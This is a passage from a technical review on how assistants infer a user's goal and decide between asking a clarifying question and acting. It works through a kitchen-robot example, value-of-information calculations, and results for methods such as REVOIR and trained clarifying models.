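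The participants also departed from the theory by regularly choosing the true statement when exaggerating the value of a feature would have led the tourist to better choices. They knew that their job was to help, and they picked their advice from menus, so the results provide little evidence about users who mumble a question while looking for a pan.

### What this means for indirect requests

People choose their words at least partly for the listener. Asking "Are there any lemons?" achieves nothing unless somebody hears it, whereas squeezing a lemon gets the cook closer to lemonade even if nobody is watching. Milli and Dragan's objection, which they tested on routes across a grid, is therefore weaker for requests than for actions. A sensible default is to interpret words pragmatically and actions literally, unless the cook is clearly demonstrating something.

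People who answer such questions seem to consider why they were asked. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025) models a customer who asks a barista, "Do you have iced tea?" when the café has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. In the model, the customer picks a question that should get a useful answer, and the barista infers from the question what the customer probably wants. The human answers to such questions came from *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (2023), which used 30 scenes like this one. In 52% of the answers, people mentioned the closest substitute, here the iced coffee. Another 18% mentioned a similar but less suitable option, 10% listed everything available and 20% offered no alternative.

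Tsvilodub and colleagues also showed 50 people answers that named the best substitute, and asked why they were reasonable. In 43% of the explanations, people referred to what the customer wanted, and in another 20% to features that mattered for it, such as being cold and non-alcoholic. Only 21% just said that the drinks were similar. This is modest support for the model, because people may explain an answer differently from how they would have arrived at it. It does suggest that if a cook making lemonade asks for lemons and there are none, the kitchen robot should say "No, but there's a bottle of lemon juice" rather than list everything in the fridge.

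A user can intend the robot to understand a question without intending it to recognize the goal behind it. Inferring the goal is then keyhole recognition rather than intended recognition, and a robot that reasons pragmatically can give too much weight to what the user didn't say. Suppose a cook is equally likely to want the robot to fetch the lemons or only to want to know whether there are any. The cook can ask the question, which fits both goals, or say "Bring me the lemons", which fits only the first. By the same calculation as for "blue" and "circle", a cook who wants the lemons fetched would ask the question only a third of the time, so a robot that hears the question would assign a probability of 0.75 to the cook only wanting to know.

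That conclusion doesn't account for politeness. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* models speakers who weigh being informative against other aims, including how they come across. If the speaker formula includes a penalty of 1.39 for giving an order, a cook who wants the lemons fetched asks the question two thirds of the time, and the probability that the cook only wants to know falls to 0.60. If the cook would never give an order, that probability stays at 0.50, because the robot can't infer anything from hearing a question instead of an order.

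The robot therefore needs to know how this cook usually asks for things. "Are there any lemons?" is probably just a question if the cook says "Bring me the salt" all day, but it may well be a request if the cook has never given a direct order.

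## When to ask instead of infer

A robot that can't tell whether "Are there any lemons?" is a request can reply, "Yes, shall I get them out?" It can also act on its best guess, or act and rely on the cook to object if the guess is wrong. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right, how much harm a mistake does and how much trouble a question causes.

### What an answer is worth

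After the cook's question, the robot's probabilities were 0.40 for lemonade, 0.50 for grilled fish and 0.10 for a shopping list. If helping with the right goal is worth 1 and helping with any other is worth 0, acting on the best guess, grilled fish, is worth 0.50 on average. Asking a question that reveals the goal is worth 1 minus a penalty for asking, so asking is better if the penalty is less than 0.50. Once the sugar is out and lemonade has a probability of 0.84, asking is better only if the penalty is less than about 0.16.

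These thresholds are the question's value of information. In general,

VoI(q) = E_o[max_a E(R | a, o)] − max_a E(R | a)

Here q is the question, o is the answer, a is what the robot does next and R is the reward. The first term is the highest reward the robot can expect after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the highest reward it can expect now. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, prove that the difference is never negative, leaving aside any penalty for asking, because the robot can always ignore the answer. The difference is zero if no answer would change what the robot does. If the robot can help only by taking out the lemons, which suits both lemonade and fish, acting is already worth 0.90 and no question can be worth more than 0.10.

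The comparison changes if the cook corrects every wrong guess. Suppose each mistake lowers the payoff by k, including the effort of correcting it. Acting first is then worth 1 − 0.50k, so it beats asking as long as a mistake lowers the payoff by less than twice as much as a question does. After the sugar, that limit rises to about six times as much. Fetching a grill pan that the cook can decline is a small mistake, but grilling the last lemon is a larger one because the cook can't undo it.

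### Why some rules never pay for a question

Q_MDP, the action rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use in CLIPS, assumes that the robot will know the goal one step later. Suppose that each step of delay lowers the score by 0.05, and that a question takes one step and lowers it by another 0.10 for the demand on the cook's attention. Committing to fish then scores 0.50, asking 0.85 and waiting 0.95. Waiting scores higher than asking because the rule treats the uncertainty as resolved after either one, and so gives no credit for the information in an answer. If the cook then does nothing informative, the robot is as unsure as before and waits again.

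Arora and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard puzzle. A tiger is behind one of two doors, opening the other door earns 100 points, and listening loses 1 point but reveals where the tiger is. They conclude that an agent using such a rule would never listen and would open a door at random. By their formula, however, listening scores 99 and opening a door scores 50, so the agent would listen. It would do so for the wrong reason, since covering its ears would score the same if that also lost 1 point.

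The assumption is harmless if the user's next action will reveal the goal, which is why Lazarski and Fernández Fisac can use a version of it in their action-separable games. Planners that track uncertainty can still ask too few questions. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) points out that planners with limited time tend to explore information-gathering actions less because these actions delay the reward. Their search may therefore never reveal how valuable the information is.

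### The most informative question can be useless

Suppose the robot must choose between fetching a jug and a grill pan, and doesn't know how many people the cook is expecting. "How many people is it for?" has four equally likely answers, so it provides 2 bits of information. But the robot would fetch the same thing whatever the answer, so asking doesn't improve the expected result. "Is it something to drink?" provides only 0.97 bits, but it raises the expected result from 0.50 to 0.90. A robot using a rule like BALI's, which picks the question that reduces uncertainty most, would ask about the number of people if that number counted as part of the goal.

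### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that uses a language model to estimate the value of a question. They call it REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. It needs no training and looks one question ahead. When answering ambiguous questions, it takes five steps on each turn:

1. A language model writes five hypotheses about what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR scales the scores into weights that add up to 1.
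2. The model writes five possible clarifying questions. For each one, it simulates the answer that a user would give under each hypothesis.
3. REVOIR updates the weights after each simulated answer, drafts a response and scores it against the hypotheses. The average score, minus the cost of the question and the answer, is the value of asking.
4. It drafts and scores a response based on the present weights, which gives the value of acting. If the user can correct the response, REVOIR adds the expected value of a second attempt.
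5. It asks the best question if asking has the higher value, and otherwise acts.

In step 4, REVOIR estimates the probability of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight. For the kitchen robot, this would be 0.50 before the sugar and 0.16 after it.

### Answering ambiguous questions

The first test used questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to the 1947 film or one of several later versions. One language model played a user who had one reading in mind, and a second model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The assistant's first answer was final in one setup, while in the other the user could correct it and let it try again.

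The table gives the results with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. ReAct is a common prompting method in which the model reasons briefly before each action. The information-gain version of REVOIR measures value by the reduction in uncertainty instead of the improvement in the answer.

| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions + corrections, if allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
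| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.54 | 1.0 + 1.3 | 0.56 |
| Information-gain version | 2.0 | 0.53 | 2.2 + 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Asks until fairly certain | 3.9 | 0.52 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.54 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Never asks | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |

The scores are close, and even a model that had seen the reference answer scored only 0.62. With this smaller model, REVOIR needed fewer questions to reach about the same quality. With two larger models, its answers were also better than ReAct's.

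REVOIR asked about half as many questions when it could expect corrections. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues varied how many words a message could contain before it was penalized. REVOIR's total of questions and corrections fell at every setting except the smallest, which is the one in the table, while the total rose for every other method that asked questions. But even the smallest setting allowed questions of up to 100 words and answers of up to 50 without penalty, so the test penalized long messages more than interruptions.

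ReAct asked fewer questions when the model did more reasoning, even though reasoning alone can't reveal which film the user has in mind. With GPT-5.4-mini set above low reasoning effort, it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues infer that the models use the extra reasoning to compose an answer, not to check whether they have understood the question.

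Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best without asking clarifying questions. Its direct answers listed the actors from several versions of the film, and the scoring didn't penalize length. Answering every interpretation of a request is often sensible when the user wants a fact, but it works poorly when the user wants a task done, such as cooking dinner.

### What the robot can learn from a correction

Suppose the robot fetches the grill pan. A cook who doesn't want fish sends it back with probability 0.9, and a cook who does sends it back with probability 0.05. If the cook returns the pan, the probability of fish falls from 0.50 to 0.05, and the probability of lemonade rises to 0.76. If the cook said "No, I'm making lemonade," the robot would learn the goal as well as it would from an answer to a question.

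Silence is also evidence, but it is weak unless users usually object to mistakes. If the cook keeps the pan, the probability that the cook wants fish rises to 0.90. That probability rises only to 0.66 if cooks who don't want fish send the pan back half the time.

A small check of REVOIR's simulated user suggests that people let mistakes pass. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues showed people logged conversations, told them what the user had meant, and asked whether the last answer would have satisfied them. People agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, including 64 of the 71 answers it accepted but only 8 of the 18 it rejected. In six of the ten cases where only the simulated user objected, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with the intended meaning. An assistant that relies on corrections may therefore get fewer from people than from the simulated user, and some users will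 leave with the wrong answer.

### Planning breakfast for a particular person

The second test, ADAPT, is closer to the kitchen robot's problem. An assistant prepares breakfast in a simulated home for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the finished meal satisfies. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could also ask while cooking.

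| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | about 2 |
| Policy fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users' preferences | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Knows every preference | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

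REVOIR with examples satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more of the users' preferences than the fine-tuned policy did, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. The comparison is fairer for new users, because the examples for familiar users also included those users' own preferences.

REVOIR's decision rule, which weighs the value of asking a question, helps only if the assistant has a good way to represent what it doesn't know. The versions of REVOIR in the table track the probability of each preference separately. Versions that tracked complete sets of preferences asked about as many questions but, without examples, satisfied only 33% to 36% of the preferences, no more than ReAct.

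REVOIR also considers one question at a time, so it can miss a question that is useful mainly because it leads to a better one.

### Training an assistant to ask better questions

An assistant can also learn which questions are valuable from their results. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to clarify requests for images. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a request. A simulated user had the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of hidden details it included.

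For each request, training compared 32 conversations and reinforced those that did better than average. Most of them included any detail that the assistant could guess from the request alone, so including it did little to lift a conversation above the average. The method rewards questions for what their answers add to what the assistant could already guess, without calculating the value of information during a conversation.

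Pranav M R and colleagues trained one version with patient users, who answered every question, and another with users who might lose patience. If the assistant could ask at most B questions, the probability that an impatient user would stop by question b was

P(stops by b) = (b/B)^1.5

These users answered about two thirds of the questions on average, and the assistant didn't know when they would stop. The table shows the share of hidden details each version recovered when it could ask one question per detail.

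| Assistant | No questions | Patient user | Impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with patient users | 13.6% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
| Trained with impatient users | 18.2% | 76.4% | 65.9% |

The untrained model recovered 14.8% without questions and 27.7% with a patient user, so nearly all the improvement came from asking better questions. Training with impatient users gave no advantage, even when the assistants were then used with impatient users. Trained assistants that could decide when to stop usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

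In a preregistered study, 76 people then tried to recreate photographs using the untrained model and the version trained with patient users. In each of 456 rounds, they looked at a photograph, wrote a request and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The table gives averages per round. The first two rows show how much the conversation improved similarity to the original, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match.

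| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity of the image | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |

The trained assistant roughly doubled the benefit of the conversation while asking people fewer questions. The gains were small in absolute terms, partly because people's first requests were already detailed, with a median of 74 words. The similarity scores don't show whether people liked the images more.

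The study tested only which questions to ask, because the assistant asked one on every turn until the participant decided to stop. When to ask needs to be measured separately. *CLEAT* (2026), another method for training assistants to clarify, asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions together, it correctly judged whether to ask in 84.0% of cases. Other methods that asked about equally often could differ substantially in that judgment.

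### What simulated users can show about real ones

The simulated users' patience followed a formula fixed in advance, but the human participants answered fewer questions when the questions were better. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough. A more realistic simulated user would therefore lose patience faster when the assistant had little left to learn.

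Simulated users also differ greatly from real users in other tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers gave more information at the start and complained less. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

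These differences can bias a test of clarifying questions in either direction. A simulated user who gives all the details at once makes questions look unnecessary, while one who answers every question fully makes them look more useful than they are. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that switching the model that played the user changed an assistant's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users were also a worse substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English than for other groups.

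Training has the same problem. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one assistant with a language model prompted to act as a user, and another with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, the first assistant won 51% of comparisons with the original assistant, no better than chance, and the second won 58%.

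Pranav M R and colleagues also used a language model to play the user, but their training did help real people, probably because their simulated user only had to report facts from a description. A user in open conversation reacts, changes direction and gets annoyed. Suh and colleagues found the largest gap between their two assistants in creative writing and no significant gap in mathematics or programming. Simulated users are therefore more reliable for testing whether a question uncovers a missing fact than for testing whether people will tolerate being asked.

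Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing assistants broadly in simulation, then checking whether the ranking holds with people on a smaller set of tasks. Nobody has yet run that check for REVOIR, whose results in both domains come from simulated users.

### What asking takes for granted

Asking can reveal a user's goal only if the user already has one. Participants in the image study could look at the photograph throughout, and the simulated breakfast users had fixed lists of preferences, but a cook who is still deciding has no goal to report. Asking "Lemonade or fish?" may lead the cook to pick one of the two options the robot happened to think of. The robot may do better to put the lemons on the counter and see what the cook does.

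Users also have to be able and willing to answer. If one cook in five replies "Whatever you think is best", the value of the robot's question falls from 0.50 to 0.40. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues simulated users who gave non-answers like this to 20% of questions, a behavior that REVOIR's user model didn't include. REVOIR still gave the best answers of the methods they compared when the first answer was final.

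The burden a question places on the user is the hardest quantity to estimate. In the image study, the trained assistant was less of a burden than the untrained one when measured in questions or minutes, but more of one when measured in words, the measure REVOIR used in the question-answering test. The burden also depends on what the user is doing. It could be almost zero while the cook waits for water to boil, but more than 0.50 when the fish is about to burn.
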